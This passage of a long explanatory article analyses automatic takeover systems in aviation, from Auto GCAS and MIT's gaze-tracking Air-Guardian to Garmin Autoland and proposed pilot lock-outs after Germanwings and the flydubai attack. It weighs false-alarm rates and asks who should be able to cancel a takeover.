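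| Time left before recovery is impossible | p | e | Crashes | Unneeded takeovers | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 seconds | 5% | 0.98 | 1 | 950 | 10.5 |
| 1.5 seconds | 50% | 0.95 | 2.5 | 50 | 3.0 |
| 0.5 seconds | 91% | 0.60 | 20 | 5 | 20.1 |
| Machine never acts | | | 50 | 0 | 50 |

All three takeover times pass the 1% threshold, but acting with 1.5 seconds left does the least harm. By then, 900 of the 950 alert pilots have started to pull up, so the system does not override them. Half of the pilots it does override have not noticed the ground, compared with one in twenty when it acts with 4 seconds left. A pilot who is unaware or unconscious is unlikely to resist the takeover. This is why Auto GCAS waits until a competent pilot would have reacted.

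Waiting from 4 seconds to 1.5 seconds also allows another 1.5 crashes for every 1,000 dives. The delay is worthwhile only because it prevents 900 unneeded takeovers, which at 0.01 each add up to 9, more than the harm from the extra crashes. If F were 0.001, the total harm would be 1.95 for acting at 4 seconds and 2.55 for waiting, so the machine should act early. The best moment for a takeover therefore depends on both how much harm an unneeded takeover does and how accurately the machine can predict the flight path.

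### Versions for light aircraft

LeClair and colleagues built a civil version by linking NASA software to a commercially available autopilot and autothrottle, and flew it for 61.3 hours on 53 flights. The system avoided the terrain when they recreated real accidents, and they reported few nuisances, but they also found critical deficiencies in the software.

A larger study of NASA's system had less favourable results. In *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System Within NASA’s Expandable Vehicle Autonomy*, Hook, Urban and colleagues (2025) simulated more than 60,000 conditions, and the system prevented a collision in 98.5% of them. They also ran it on recordings of more than 8,000 real flights, totalling over 3,000 hours. More than 30% of the flights contained an unnecessary activation, and the problem was worst around airports. False activations occurred during practice emergency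 landings and when pilots touched down and took off again without stopping. Errors in the recorded altitudes also caused some, so the rate in flight might be lower.

Even so, it is far too high by the takeover rule. Thirty per cent of 8,000 flights is 2,400. LeClair and colleagues give a US rate for fatal general aviation accidents of 0.98 per 100,000 hours, from all causes, which implies about 0.03 fatal accidents in 3,000 hours. The number of flights with an unneeded takeover for each fatal accident would be roughly

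2,400 ÷ 0.03 = 80,000

In the example above, the acceptable number of unneeded takeovers was about 95. Suppressing the system near runways would prevent many false activations but also remove protection where aircraft fly low.

The way the system connects to the aircraft can limit the harm from a wrong activation. LeClair and colleagues propose sending its commands through the normal autopilot, which moves the controls only at ordinary rates, and letting the pilot disconnect it immediately. A fault could still cause a climb or turn at the wrong time, but could not by itself drive the controls to their limits.

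Researchers have also tested automatic takeovers to avoid other aircraft. Aerospace America describes trials in which two helicopters flew towards each other and software took control of one, an S-76.

### What would carry over to airliners

An airliner cannot pull 5 g, and certified autopilots generally stay below 2 g. This matters less in a normal descent than in a fighter's dive. The crew of the Airbus that crashed near Strasbourg had selected a descent of 3,300 feet a minute, or 55 feet a second. In such a shallow descent, the height lost in levelling off is close to

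(rate of descent)² ÷ [2g(n − 1)]

A 2 g recovery loses about 47 feet of altitude. A gentle 1.25 g recovery loses about 190 feet, so it would have to start earlier, but by less than three seconds.

Rising ground is harder to avoid, because the aircraft may not be able to climb as steeply as the slope. A fighter has enough thrust to rely on a single wings-level climb, but slower aircraft may not, so the FAA VAIL Project gives them at least three escape paths (straight ahead, left and right). The software chooses among them. LeClair and colleagues found early signs that several paths reduce the g-force needed to escape, which they consider promising for airliners too.

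Unbelted passengers make an unneeded takeover more harmful, although a pull-up is less dangerous to them than the sudden dives on Qantas 72. A pull-up presses seated people down instead of throwing them upwards, but anyone standing may fall. The software would also have to level off gently afterwards. Passengers also increase the harm from a crash. The threshold for taking control should depend on the ratio of these two harms, so the presence of passengers does not by itself justify raising it.

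An airliner also has two pilots and a terrain warning system, so the crew will often correct a dangerous descent before a takeover is necessary. That is a reason for the automatic system to wait, but a gentle automatic recovery has to start sooner than a pilot's hardest pull-up, so the system has less time to distinguish a crew that is unaware of the danger from one that is about to act. NLR, the Dutch aerospace research centre, suggests first identifying where automatic recovery would interfere with normal airline flying, and notes that pilots insist on final authority.

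Regulators would also have to decide how many crashes the system may cause. For light aircraft, LeClair and colleagues propose using a *risk ratio*, a measure already applied to TCAS, which divides the risk of collision with the system by the risk without it. Suppose there would be 1,000 crashes without the system, it prevents 985 of them, and it causes five others. The ratio is then

(15 + 5) ÷ 1,000 = 0.02

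The system would prevent 98% of the deaths if every crash killed the same number of people. But the five crashes it caused would kill people whose flights would otherwise have landed safely, and a regulator that puts "do no harm" first may weigh those deaths more heavily than the deaths prevented.

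## Air-Guardian: an AI that watches where the pilot looks

Auto GCAS judges danger from the aircraft's path and waits until almost no time is left before acting. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) have tried to detect trouble earlier by tracking the pilot's eyes. Their system, Air-Guardian, takes control when the pilot is looking at a different part of the scene from the one that influences its neural network's output. In a simulator, it halved the collision rate of six people with no pilot training. However, the tests do not show that comparing the pilot's attention with the network's caused the improvement, and a pilot can have good reasons to look elsewhere.

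### How the system decides who flies

In *Cooperative Flight Control Using Visual-Attention*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2022) built the guardian from a neural network with two parts. A convolutional part picks out visual features, such as edges and shapes, and a closed-form continuous-depth network (CfC) turns them into flight commands. The CfC carries information from one image to the next in an internal state that changes continuously over time. The computer can calculate this state directly from a formula instead of solving a differential equation step by step.

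The system then compares the pilot with the network:

1. An eye tracker finds where the pilot is looking.
2. The guardian's network processes the same scene and calculates its own command.
3. Software produces a *saliency map* of the image, in which the brightest areas should be those that influenced the network most.
4. The software reduces the pilot's attention and the saliency map to one point each and measures the distance between the points.
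5. If the distance is small, the pilot flies. If it exceeds a threshold, the guardian takes control.

The point that stands for a map is its weighted centre:

centre = Σ (brightness × position) ÷ Σ brightness

Leaving out any added safety constraints, the command that reaches the aircraft is

u = I · u_G + (1 − I) · u_P

Here u_G is the guardian's command, u_P is the pilot's, and I is the level of intervention. A value of I between 0 and 1 would blend the two commands. The simulator tests used only I = 0 or I = 1, so control switched completely. One equation in the paper reverses the rule for I, but the text is clear. Yin and colleagues chose the threshold to balance pilot control against intervention during the experiments, rather than deriving it from the chance of a crash.

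### What the simulator and drone tests found

In the simulator, the six testers flew a fixed-wing aircraft towards waypoints. Their collision rate was 46% when they flew alone and 23% with the guardian.

In the outdoor test, six people flew a quadrotor drone towards a red camping chair. Each made 16 flights from four starting points, half of them with the guardian on. The drone's network had learned to fly towards a target from about 100 expert demonstrations in woodland, recorded in several seasons. The averages and standard deviations were as follows:

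| Measure | Person alone | With the guardian | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greatest distance from the straight line to the chair | 1.03 ± 0.55 | 0.86 ± 0.62 | 0.05 |
| Highest speed | 1.56 ± 0.52 | 1.10 ± 0.50 | 0.0000016 |

The units are presumably metres and metres per second, so the drone was flying at about walking pace. The difference in distance could easily be due to chance. The difference in speed is much clearer, but it may have little to do with attention. If the guardian had learned to fly slowly, any takeover would have reduced the top speed, whatever triggered it.

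The drone results seem to have used a substitute for the pilot's gaze. Yin and colleagues first took the human attention map from a second network trained to imitate one pilot, then made flights with an eye tracker and put those in the supplementary material. They also never tested the guardian flying alone, so we can't tell whether sharing control was better than leaving the pilot out. A fairer test of the attention signal would compare the takeovers it triggers with takeovers of the same total length at random moments.

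MIT News announced that the guardian "reduced the risk level of flights" and made people more likely to reach their targets. A June 2026 *Forbes* article, quoted in MIT News' *Virtual Co-Pilots And Beyond*, still repeats the claim. The fall in collisions in the simulator supports it. For the drone, the paper infers lower risk from a lower speed and a straighter path.

Airline flying is very different. An airline pilot often flies in cloud, where a forward camera shows nothing useful, and relies on instruments that are not in the guardian's image. Looking down at the altimeter is good practice then, but the rule could treat it as inattention. The tests also had no second pilot, radio calls or system failures.

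### Does looking elsewhere mean danger?

Air-Guardian should be most useful to a pilot with tunnel vision. The F-22 pilot over Alaska was concentrating on one display while his aircraft rolled past vertical. A guardian whose network responded strongly to the tilting horizon might have detected that he was looking elsewhere well before Auto GCAS needed to act.

A pilot who has seen something the network missed produces the same signal. Suppose he notices a glider on the left while the network responds only to the runway ahead. He looks left, the distance between the two points grows, and the guardian takes control even though the pilot has the better information. If it then steers back towards the runway, it could undo his attempt to avoid the glider.

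The opposite error occurs when the pilot looks at the right thing but misunderstands it. The captain of United 173 read the fuel gauge correctly but did not grasp how little time was left. The crew near Strasbourg had the selected descent in front of them but mistook it for a different setting. Even a version of Air-Guardian that included the instruments could have left these pilots in control, because it does not check a pilot's actions when the pilot's attention map agrees with the AI's. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that the system therefore cannot fully guarantee safety, and they propose adding constraints on unsafe commands.

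Reducing a map to its centre can also give a pilot who looks at empty space a better score than one who looks at a hazard. If the guardian's map has two equally bright hazards, 50 and 200 pixels from the left edge, their centre is at 125 pixels. A pilot staring at the empty space there scores a perfect match, while a pilot looking straight at the first hazard is 75 pixels away.

Even a fairly accurate signal would cause many unneeded takeovers, because danger is rare. As an invented example, let one moment in 1,000 be dangerous, and let the pilot's gaze disagree with the map in 80% of dangerous moments and 10% of safe ones. After a disagreement, the chance of danger is

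(0.001 × 0.8) ÷ (0.001 × 0.8 + 0.999 × 0.1) ≈ 0.8%

That is about 125 unneeded takeovers for each needed one, and it is just below the 1% threshold at which the machine should take over in the earlier example.

Gaze seems more useful as a second piece of evidence. Suppose a terrain alert is present in 90% of dangerous moments and 1% of safe ones, wherever the pilot is looking. With the alert alone, the chance of danger is about 8%. If the pilot is also looking elsewhere, it rises to about 42%. A system could therefore wait longer to act when the pilot is looking at the hill than when the pilot isn't.

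*Visual Attention Prediction Improves Performance of Autonomous Drone Racing Agents* (2022) trained a network to predict where human racing pilots would look. Controllers that used these predictions raced better than controllers that used the images directly. This suggests that expert gaze contains information useful for steering, but the experiment did not test whether an unusual glance signals danger.

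### Does a saliency map show what the network uses?

Stephanie Gil, a Harvard computer scientist who did not work on Air-Guardian, thought that using attention could allow earlier interventions and make them easier for pilots to interpret, according to Mobility Engineering Technology's *AI Co-Pilot Enhances Human Precision for Safer Aviation*. Both benefits depend on whether the saliency map accurately shows what the network relies on.

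Air-Guardian makes its maps with *VisualBackProp*, a method that Bojarski, Firner and colleagues (2016) developed for debugging self-driving cars. The software averages the responses in each convolutional layer. It then enlarges the deepest layer's average to the size of the previous layer's average, multiplies the two, and repeats this layer by layer back to the original image. The method is fast enough to run in flight, since it takes less computation than the network needs to process the image once.

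However, VisualBackProp starts from the last convolutional layer, so it leaves out the CfC that chooses the command. Two guardians with identical convolutional layers would produce the same map of the same image even if one steered left and the other right. The map shows which features the convolutional layers responded to, but not whether the CfC used them.

This also undermines the paper's mathematical proof of safety. The proof treats the map as a gradient, a measure of how much the command would change if the image changed slightly, but Bojarski and colleagues state that their method passes back values, not gradients. The argument would fail even with real gradients. If a pilot always steered 10 degrees to the right of the guardian, both sets of commands would respond to changes in the image in the same way, so the gradients would match even though the headings differed. The proof also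 assumes that the guardian's own commands keep a safe aircraft safe, which is much of what it needs to prove.

Tests of other saliency methods have given mixed results. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) reports that Adebayo and colleagues found some maps insensitive to the network's learned parameters, and that several methods did little better than a random ranking of the pixels in a test by Hooker and colleagues. Later researchers showed that the choice of replacement for deleted pixels can distort such tests, so those scores may be too low.

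*Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) is the study closest to flying, because it examined networks that play video games. In *Breakout*, the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks, and one saliency map was bright around a gap in the wall, as if the network were aiming for it. If it were, the bright area should have followed the gap when the researchers mirrored the wall, but it did not. The researchers also collected 46 published claims based on saliency maps. All of them treated bright areas as the network's focus, as Air-Guardian does, but only three had further experimental evidence.

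Some maps do pass a direct test of whether they show what a network relies on. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) applied a mapping method called Grad-CAM to a network that recognises hand signs. Deleting the pixels that the map ranked highest first reduced the network's confidence about 2.6 times as fast as deleting pixels at random. A variant of the method produced maps that fitted tightly around the fingers, but these were less faithful because the network was using the whole hand. Engineers could test Air-Guardian in the same way, by blurring the areas its map highlights and checking whether the steering command changes more than when they blur other areas.

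### Blending two commands or switching between them

Air-Guardian's formula can blend the pilot's and the machine's commands, so the aircraft does not jerk from one to the other. A wrong intervention at I = 0.2 also does less harm than a complete takeover. Blending works well when the two commands have the same direction and differ only in amount, as when one pulls up harder than the other.

It can be disastrous when they choose different ways round an obstacle. If the pilot turns 20 degrees left and the guardian 20 degrees right, an equal blend is

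0.5 × (−20) + 0.5 × 20 = 0 degrees

and the aircraft flies straight into the obstacle that both were avoiding. A weak blend can also miss a rescue, because a pilot who is pulling hard towards a stall may still outweigh the guardian.

With switching, each command comes entirely from either the pilot or the guardian, but the pilot has to know which one is flying. People who gave feedback on Air-Guardian suggested an indicator, such as a bar, to show when the guardian takes over, but a pilot with tunnel vision might not notice it.

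A safety filter partly avoids both problems. It passes on the pilot's command unless the command would break a limit, in which case it changes the command as little as possible. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports tests of such a filter on the X-62, a modified F-16, in September 2024. The filter adjusted the commands for load factor and roll rate and succeeded at all 14 test points, including some where the pilot deliberately pushed against the limits. It responds to the state of the aircraft, so it works the same way wherever the pilot is looking. Like the flight control system on Qantas 72, it still depends on having the right limits and sound data.

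### Flip-Team: will the human step in?

Banik and Hovakimyan (2026), in *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams*, argue for switching. They point out that blending usually depends on guessing the human's intent and on hand-tuned rules, and that it requires the human to give commands constantly. Their method, Flip-Team, calculates when to switch control, accounting for how likely the human is to override the machine.

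Suppose the machine is flying, and leaving it in control would cost D more than having the human fly. Taking over costs the human h in attention and effort, and arranging a handover costs the machine a. If the human tries to take over unasked, he succeeds with probability p. The expected extra costs are then:

| Choice | Expected extra cost |
|---|---|
| Leave the machine in control | D |
| Human overrides unasked | h + (1 − p)D |
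| Machine asks and the human takes over | h + a |

An unasked override beats doing nothing when D > h ÷ p, and it beats an arranged handover when D < a ÷ (1 − p). Both can be true only if p is above the threshold

p* = h ÷ (h + a)

Banik and Hovakimyan set h at 0.3 and a at 0.2, which gives a threshold of 0.6. If D is 0.55, an alert human with p = 0.7 should override, because the expected cost is 0.465, compared with 0.5 for a handover. With p = 0.3, the expected cost of an override rises to 0.685, so the machine should ask for help. The machine should therefore ask for help sooner when its pilot is unlikely to step in.

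The human always has the higher authority in Flip-Team, so the machine cannot take control without the human's agreement. The method suits a pilot who is monitoring an autopilot, but it could not rescue a pilot who is flying into a hill.

The test was a simulation of a quadrotor descending to a set height over three seconds. A second control program played the human. It corrected errors faster than the autonomous controller but at a higher cost. Over 1,000 runs the results were:

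| Strategy | Total cost | Time under "human" control |
|---|---|---|
| Flip-Team | 40.5 | 56% |
| Always human | 43.2 | 100% |
| Always machine | 45.6 | 0% |
| Human flies whenever the error exceeds a fixed limit | 55.3 | 41% |

Flip-Team's cost was 6% lower than the human's and 11% lower than the machine's. The paper's conclusion gives these figures as 35% and 47%, which do not match its results. Some advantage was almost guaranteed, because the method minimises the same cost that the test measured and was given the exact value of p. The fixed limit's poor result is more informative. It shows that switching control based on error alone can be worse than never switching, although a different limit might have done better.

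### Estimating whether a pilot is paying attention

In real use, Flip-Team would have to estimate p from the pilot's past behaviour. Banik and Hovakimyan propose updating the estimate at each step:

new estimate = λ × old estimate + (1 − λ) × (1 if the human overrode, otherwise 0)

A value of λ near 1 makes the estimate change slowly. The estimate has not yet been tested on people, and it would be hard to apply to airline pilots, who rarely need to override a good autopilot. After a long, uneventful flight, it would be close to zero for both an alert pilot and a sleeping one. Eye tracking could help tell them apart, because an alert pilot keeps scanning the instruments even when there is nothing to correct.

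Eye trackers are already useful where their mistakes do little harm. Researchers have used recorded eye movements to find lapses in cross-checking during go-arounds, when a crew abandons a landing and climbs away, so that instructors can correct the pilots' scanning afterwards. BEA has recommended eye tracking for studying how pilots monitor their instruments. If the tracker misjudges a pilot in training, an instructor can ask him what he was looking at. In flight, if the system only gave advice, a false alarm about the pilot's attention could at worst distract him, but under Air-Guardian's rule it would take control of the aircraft away from him.

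## When a pilot cannot fly or means to crash

A pilot who has fainted is easier to identify than one who is looking in the wrong place, because a machine can prompt him and wait for a response. Garmin Autoland, an emergency system for light aircraft and small jets, prompts the pilot and lands the aircraft if nobody responds. This test cannot stop a pilot who means to crash, since he can respond and then cancel the landing. A Germanwings co-pilot deliberately flew an Airbus into the French Alps in 2015, and prosecutors allege that a flydubai co-pilot tried to crash an airliner in September 2026. The flydubai case has revived proposals for an autopilot that pilots cannot switch off.

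### How Garmin Autoland takes over

A pilot in distress or a passenger can start Autoland by pressing a button. The FAA's *Emergency Autoland Overview* describes two ways it can also start by itself. It can start after the system detects erratic flying and steadies the aircraft, or after an automatic emergency descent, which brings the aircraft down to thicker air when the cabin loses pressure. In both cases, the system then checks whether the pilot responds and takes over only if the pilot does not.

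When the flying is erratic, the system escalates in stages, which AOPA's *Hands off* sets out for private pilots:

1. If the aircraft gets too fast, too slow or too steeply banked, software gently nudges the controls.
2. If the pilot keeps fighting the nudges, as a disoriented pilot in cloud might, the autopilot levels the aircraft.
3. If the pilot does not switch off this levelling mode after a while, Autoland begins the landing.

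Each stage gives a healthy pilot a chance to show that he is in control, and costs him little if he does.

Autoland chooses an airport by distance, runway length, fuel range and other factors, according to Garmin. It sends an emergency transponder code and broadcasts a Mayday call on both the pilot's last selected frequency and the emergency frequency. After a 25-second pause in which controllers can move other traffic, it announces that the pilot is incapacitated and gives the place and time of landing. According to AviationPros' *Garmin Revolutionizes the Aviation Industry with the First Autoland System*, the aircraft flies a holding pattern if it needs more time to descend or slow down. The system then lowers the landing gear and flaps, lands, brakes along the centreline and shuts down the engine so that people can get out safely.

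The pilot keeps authority throughout, because one press of the autopilot button or the disconnect button on the controls cancels Autoland. A passenger might press one by accident, so a message then explains how to start Autoland again.

Without such a system, a passenger may have to land the aircraft. AIN's *NTSB* (2026) reports that one did so in a King Air C90A in 2024 after the pilot had a fatal cardiac arrest.

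### The first emergency use

Autoland first engaged in a real emergency on 20 December 2025, in Colorado. A Beechcraft King Air B200, a twin-engine turboprop, had left Aspen with two pilots and no passengers. Thurber, in *Garmin Autoland Logs First In-service Activation*, quotes the operator as saying that the cabin suddenly lost pressure as the aircraft climbed through 23,000 feet. The pilots put on oxygen masks, Autoland engaged, and the aircraft landed safely near Denver.

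Neither pilot was incapacitated, although the automatic radio messages reported pilot incapacitation. The crew chose to leave the system on as a "conservative judgment", according to AVweb's *Garmin Autoland Activation Was Crew Decision*. The operator also said the pilots were ready to take over if the system malfunctioned, according to SlashGear's *First Emergency 'Autoland'*.

Their choice was reasonable. Lack of oxygen impairs judgement, often without the person noticing, so a pilot who has just lost cabin pressure has reason to distrust the feeling that he is fine. But the flight also showed a weakness in using silence to detect incapacity, because the software could not distinguish two pilots who had decided to do nothing from two who had passed out. The error did little harm because either pilot could have ended the takeover at any moment.

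AvBrief's *Autoland Saves King Air, Everyone Safe, FAA, NTSB Launch Probes (Updated)* reports that the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board opened investigations. Neither seems to have published findings, so the explanation of the crew's decisions still comes from the operator.

By October 2026, more than 2,500 aircraft had Autoland, but its only recorded use in a real emergency was still the one in Colorado (Daleo, 2026, *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland*). One success is weak evidence of reliability, because a system that failed half the time would have had an even chance of the same result. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of landings fail, Garmin would need about 300 consecutive successful landings (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 5%). Test flights can count towards the 300 only if they resemble real emergencies.

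### Why an airliner cannot yet do the same

Airline pilots also collapse. In 2024 a Lufthansa aircraft flew over Spain for ten minutes with no conscious pilot at the controls, because the co-pilot had fainted while the captain was in the lavatory. Enikos.gr's *Στο μικροσκόπιο εκ νέου οι όροι για την ασφάλεια του πιλοτηρίου*, a Greek summary of a Guardian article, reports that the captain eventually got back into the cockpit with an emergency code.

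An airliner can fly on autopilot and, at suitable airports, land automatically, but a crew has to prepare the landing. Andrei Patrakov, founder of a Russian flight-safety service, says in РИАМО's *Полет рейса Flydubai мог закончиться катастрофой* that pilots still have to set the autopilot's targets, supervise it and lower the landing gear.

They also have to warn the controllers. On 3 November 2011 a Singapore Airlines Boeing 777 was landing automatically at Munich, guided by a radio beam that marks the centre of the runway. Aerossurance's *B777 in Autoland Mode Left Runway When Another Aircraft Interfered* (2018) explains that the crew had not told air traffic control about the automatic landing. The controllers let another aircraft take off, which disturbed the beam, and the 777 veered off one side of the runway and then the other before stopping on the grass. An emergency system for airliners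 would therefore have to do several jobs that the crew now does, as Garmin's does in smaller aircraft. Solving these engineering problems well would help any crew that could no longer fly, but a crew member who means to crash raises a different problem.

### Germanwings 9525

On 24 March 2015 a Germanwings Airbus A320 hit a mountainside in the French Alps, killing all 150 people aboard. According to *Bảo vệ buồng lái khi nguy cơ đến từ chính phi công*, an article in the Vietnamese newspaper Báo Gia Lai, France's air accident investigation agency, the BEA, concluded that the co-pilot had deliberately set the autopilot to descend while alone in the cockpit. He kept the door locked and did not respond to the people outside, who could not get in.

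The aircraft's equipment worked as its designers intended. The autopilot flew to a target a pilot had chosen, as in the crash near Strasbourg, and envelope protection took no account of the terrain. The reinforced cockpit door, a type airlines had adopted after the attacks of 11 September 2001, kept out people trying to save the aircraft.

A system like Auto GCAS could have detected the danger from the A320's flight path and a terrain map, regardless of why the plane was descending. The co-pilot's intent still matters because a pilot who wants to crash will switch off such a system if he can.

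Regulators and airlines responded with rules about who must be in the cockpit and how pilots are assessed. EASA advised in 2015 that two authorised people should always be in the cockpit, then in 2016 let airlines decide on the basis of a risk assessment. On 18 May 2026 it restored the advice, specifying that at least one of the two should be a pilot at the controls. The advice also addresses the risk of a pilot collapsing while alone in the cockpit. In 2018 the European Union adopted rules requiring pilots to have a psychological assessment before they start flying for an airline.

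Enikos.gr mentions a Mozambique Airlines flight in 2013, before the Germanwings crash, on which 33 people died in what investigators judged to be a pilot's suicide. It also quotes Philip Baum, an aviation security specialist, who argues that pilot suicide has killed more people on commercial aircraft since 2001 than terrorism has.

### Flydubai FZ1073

Prosecutors in the United Arab Emirates say that the co-pilot of a flydubai airliner attacked the captain on a flight from Dubai to Tel Aviv on 30 September 2026. *UAE Probe Uncovers Shocking Details of Flydubai Cockpit Attack Plot* (Pavithran, 2026) reports the fullest official account, the Attorney-General's statement of 9 October. The statement alleges that the co-pilot had planned to seize the aircraft and crash it into the passenger terminal at Ben Gurion Airport.

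The captain resisted and tried to call for help. A pilot travelling aboard to fly the return leg noticed unusual activity at the cockpit door and got in. He, a cabin crew member and several passengers rescued the captain and restrained the co-pilot. The return flight's captain and co-pilot then regained control and landed at Tabuk in Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors claim that the suspect confessed in front of his lawyer and said he acted alone. No court is known to have ruled on these allegations.

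Reports differ on how many people were aboard. NPR's *FlyDubai attacker intended to crash plane into Tel Aviv airport, investigation finds* (2026) gives 172, a figure attributed to the airline in the first days after the incident. The Straits Times' *Flydubai resumes flights to Israel halted after September pilot crash attempt* (2026), a Reuters report from December, gives 174. The later figure is now the usual one, but nobody seems to have explained the difference.

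NPR also cites data from the tracking website Flightradar24 showing that the aircraft descended more than 14,000 feet in under 30 seconds. If that is right, an aircraft at 35,000 feet falling at the same rate would hit the sea in at most

35,000 ÷ (14,000 ÷ 30) = 75 seconds

Any machine or remote operator would have had about a minute to understand the situation and act.

Screening had not stopped the co-pilot. Khaleej Times' *Flydubai investigation* (2026) reports that prosecutors found that he met the airline's professional and security requirements, and that none of the checks revealed his alleged beliefs or intentions. The Indian Express' *Smit Machchhar's heroism forces a rethink of cockpit safety*, an opinion article, argues that psychological tests usually screen for instability, not ideology or malice. Having two people in the cockpit did not prevent the attack either, but it meant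 someone was there to resist it.

### Autopilots that pilots cannot switch off

The idea of shutting pilots out predates both cases. In 2006 Boeing patented an "uninterruptible autopilot" to counter hijackers, but no airliner has used it. According to Mint's *In a world of drones and self-driving cars*, the patented system would detect a security breach, disconnect the pilots' controls and hand the aircraft to a certified pilot on the ground through an encrypted satellite link.

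The proposals made since the flydubai attack differ mainly in how much authority they would take from the pilots:

- **Boeing** is planning new automated safeguards for its next generation of aircraft, to make a deliberate or accidental crash harder. Pilots would keep the final say. This comes from unnamed sources in the Wall Street Journal, as summarised in ПРАЙМ's *WSJ* (2026). Boeing declined to comment on preventing deliberate crashes.
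- **Oleg Panteleev**, who heads the Russian aviation agency AviaPort, can imagine a mode that takes over when pilots show signs of incapacity or destructive intent and lands at the nearest suitable airport. He considers it technically possible.
- **The Indian Express** article sees an override from the ground as the likely next step towards aircraft without pilots. It notes that no regulator has been willing to decide who would hold the key.

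Panteleev warns in ПРАЙМ's *Эксперт допустил внедрение автоматической посадки самолета* (2026) that a steep descent alone does not justify removing a pilot, because a crew that has lost cabin pressure may need to descend fast. The Colorado aircraft had lost cabin pressure, and Garmin's software makes an emergency descent when that happens. A detector would need more evidence, such as terrain ahead, a struggle in the cockpit or a pilot who refuses to answer. But a crew dealing with smoke or a violent loss of control may also be slow to answer and sound as though they are struggling.

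A ground pilot could use judgement that software lacks, but would have to decide from a distance and in very little time. The link to the ground would also have to keep working while the aircraft manoeuvred violently. The aircraft might crash while the ground pilot waited to be sure, but acting at the first sign of trouble might mean taking control from a crew that was handling a real emergency well.

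### Why nearly every alarm would be false

Hostile pilots are much rarer than the dangerous moments in the Air-Guardian example, so even an extremely accurate detector would mostly accuse innocent pilots. Let h be the share of flights with a hostile pilot, d the chance that the detector catches him, and f the chance of a false alarm on an ordinary flight. The share of alarms that are true is then

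hd ÷ [hd + (1 − h)f]

Suppose that 1 flight in 10 million has a hostile pilot, and that the detector catches 99.9% of them and gives one false alarm per 100,000 flights. In 10 million flights it would give about one true alarm and 100 false ones, so the share of true alarms is

0.999 ÷ (0.999 + 100) ≈ 1%

The result depends heavily on both rates:

| False alarms | 1 hostile pilot in 10 million flights | 1 in 100 million flights |
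|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 flights | 1% of alarms true | 0.1% |
| 1 in 1 million flights | 9% | 1% |
| 1 in 10 million flights | 50% | 9% |

The right-hand column is probably more realistic. Airlines operate more than 30 million flights in a normal year, so a rate of 1 in 10 million would mean at least three hostile pilots a year. Enikos.gr lists two crashes since 2013 that investigators attributed to a pilot's intent, and three disasters whose causes remain unproven. Including flydubai, that is at most six cases in about 13 years, though the list may be incomplete.

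In the Auto GCAS example, a 1% chance of danger was about enough to justify a takeover, but an unneeded takeover there was a brief pull-up that the pilot could interrupt, whereas a lock-out lasts until the aircraft has landed. At the original rates, there would be 100 needless lock-outs for each hostile pilot stopped. If one in 100 of those lock-outs ended in a crash, the system would cause as many crashes as it prevented. It would take about 300 flawless automatic landings to show that they crash less often than that, and Autoland has made only one in a real emergency.

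Airlines could measure the false-alarm rate by running the detector silently, with no power to act, and counting its alarms. If there are none in N flights, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/N. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 100,000 would take 300,000 flights, and showing that it is below 1 in 10 million would take 30 million, roughly a year of the world's airline traffic. The detection rate is much harder to measure. By the same rule, showing that a detector catches 99.9% of hostile pilots would take about 3,000 attacks, all of them caught. Engineers would have to rely on simulated attacks, and a real attacker might behave differently from an actor.

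Incapacity is easier to detect than hostile intent because the software can prompt the pilot to respond. In an invented example, the pilot collapses on 1 flight in 100,000, and the software wrongly suspects a collapse on 1 flight in 1,000. If only 1 in 1,000 of the healthy pilots it prompts fails to respond, false takeovers fall to one in a million flights, and about 10 of every 11 takeovers would be needed. Prompting does not help identify a hostile pilot, who can give the same answer as an innocent one.

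Designers can also raise the share of alarms that are true by ignoring intent. A system that prevents flight into terrain for any reason would stop crashes caused by disorientation or crew error as well as murder. If there are ten accidental crashes for each deliberate one, and the detection and false-alarm rates are the same as before, the share of true alarms rises from 1% to about 10%. Boeing's reported plan would benefit from this because it covers both accidental and deliberate crashes. It could not stop every attack, because an aircraft coming in to land has to fly close to the ground and to buildings, so its path may look normal until very late.

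### Hacking, and the crew's last remedy

A system that can take control of an aircraft from its pilots could also let someone who is not aboard control it. The Wall Street Journal report says these systems never reached passenger aircraft because of the risk of hacking, and Mint adds that a software failure could trigger them. Encryption makes an intrusion harder but does not protect against a stolen key or a hostile employee at the control centre, so the insider risk moves there from the cockpit.

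An intrusion could also affect many aircraft at once, which a single hostile pilot cannot do. If the system prevents one crash per 10 million flights, an intrusion that brought down 50 aircraft would cancel the benefit of 500 million flights. Software that runs entirely on the aircraft and accepts no outside commands avoids much of this danger. But it cannot use the ground pilot's judgement, and the people who write and update it must still be trustworthy.

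The other objection is that pilots sometimes have to disconnect a machine to survive. The captain on the flight before Lion Air 610 did this by cutting out MCAS. If the software had locked him out, he could not have corrected it. At Munich, too, the machine's information about the aircraft's path was wrong.

A lock-out cannot simply switch itself off when its data look doubtful, as Auto GCAS does. If it hands the aircraft back whenever something seems wrong, it may hand it back to the attacker, and if it keeps control, it may fly on with bad data. The choice of who can cancel a takeover decides which of these errors is more likely:

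| Who can cancel | Hostile pilot | Collapsed pilot, nobody else able to fly | Machine wrong, pilots fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any pilot, as with Autoland | He cancels the rescue | Rescue continues | A pilot can correct it |
| Two people aboard, acting together | Rescue continues if the other person refuses | Rescue continues | Both must recognise the fault in time |
| An operator on the ground | Rescue continues if the operator judges correctly | Rescue continues | The crew depends on the operator and the link |
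| Nobody | Rescue continues | Rescue continues | The crew has no remedy |

Requiring two people to cancel the machine's intervention looks like the best compromise for an airliner, though it is untested. It would have stopped the Germanwings co-pilot, who was alone, from cancelling, while still letting a normal crew overrule a faulty machine. The rule would work poorly if one pilot were unconscious. It would also make cancelling slower, and the pilots of Ethiopian 302 had little time. It would therefore suit a narrow system that prevents flight into terrain better than a full lock-out, because a fault in the narrow system could do less harm before two people stopped it.

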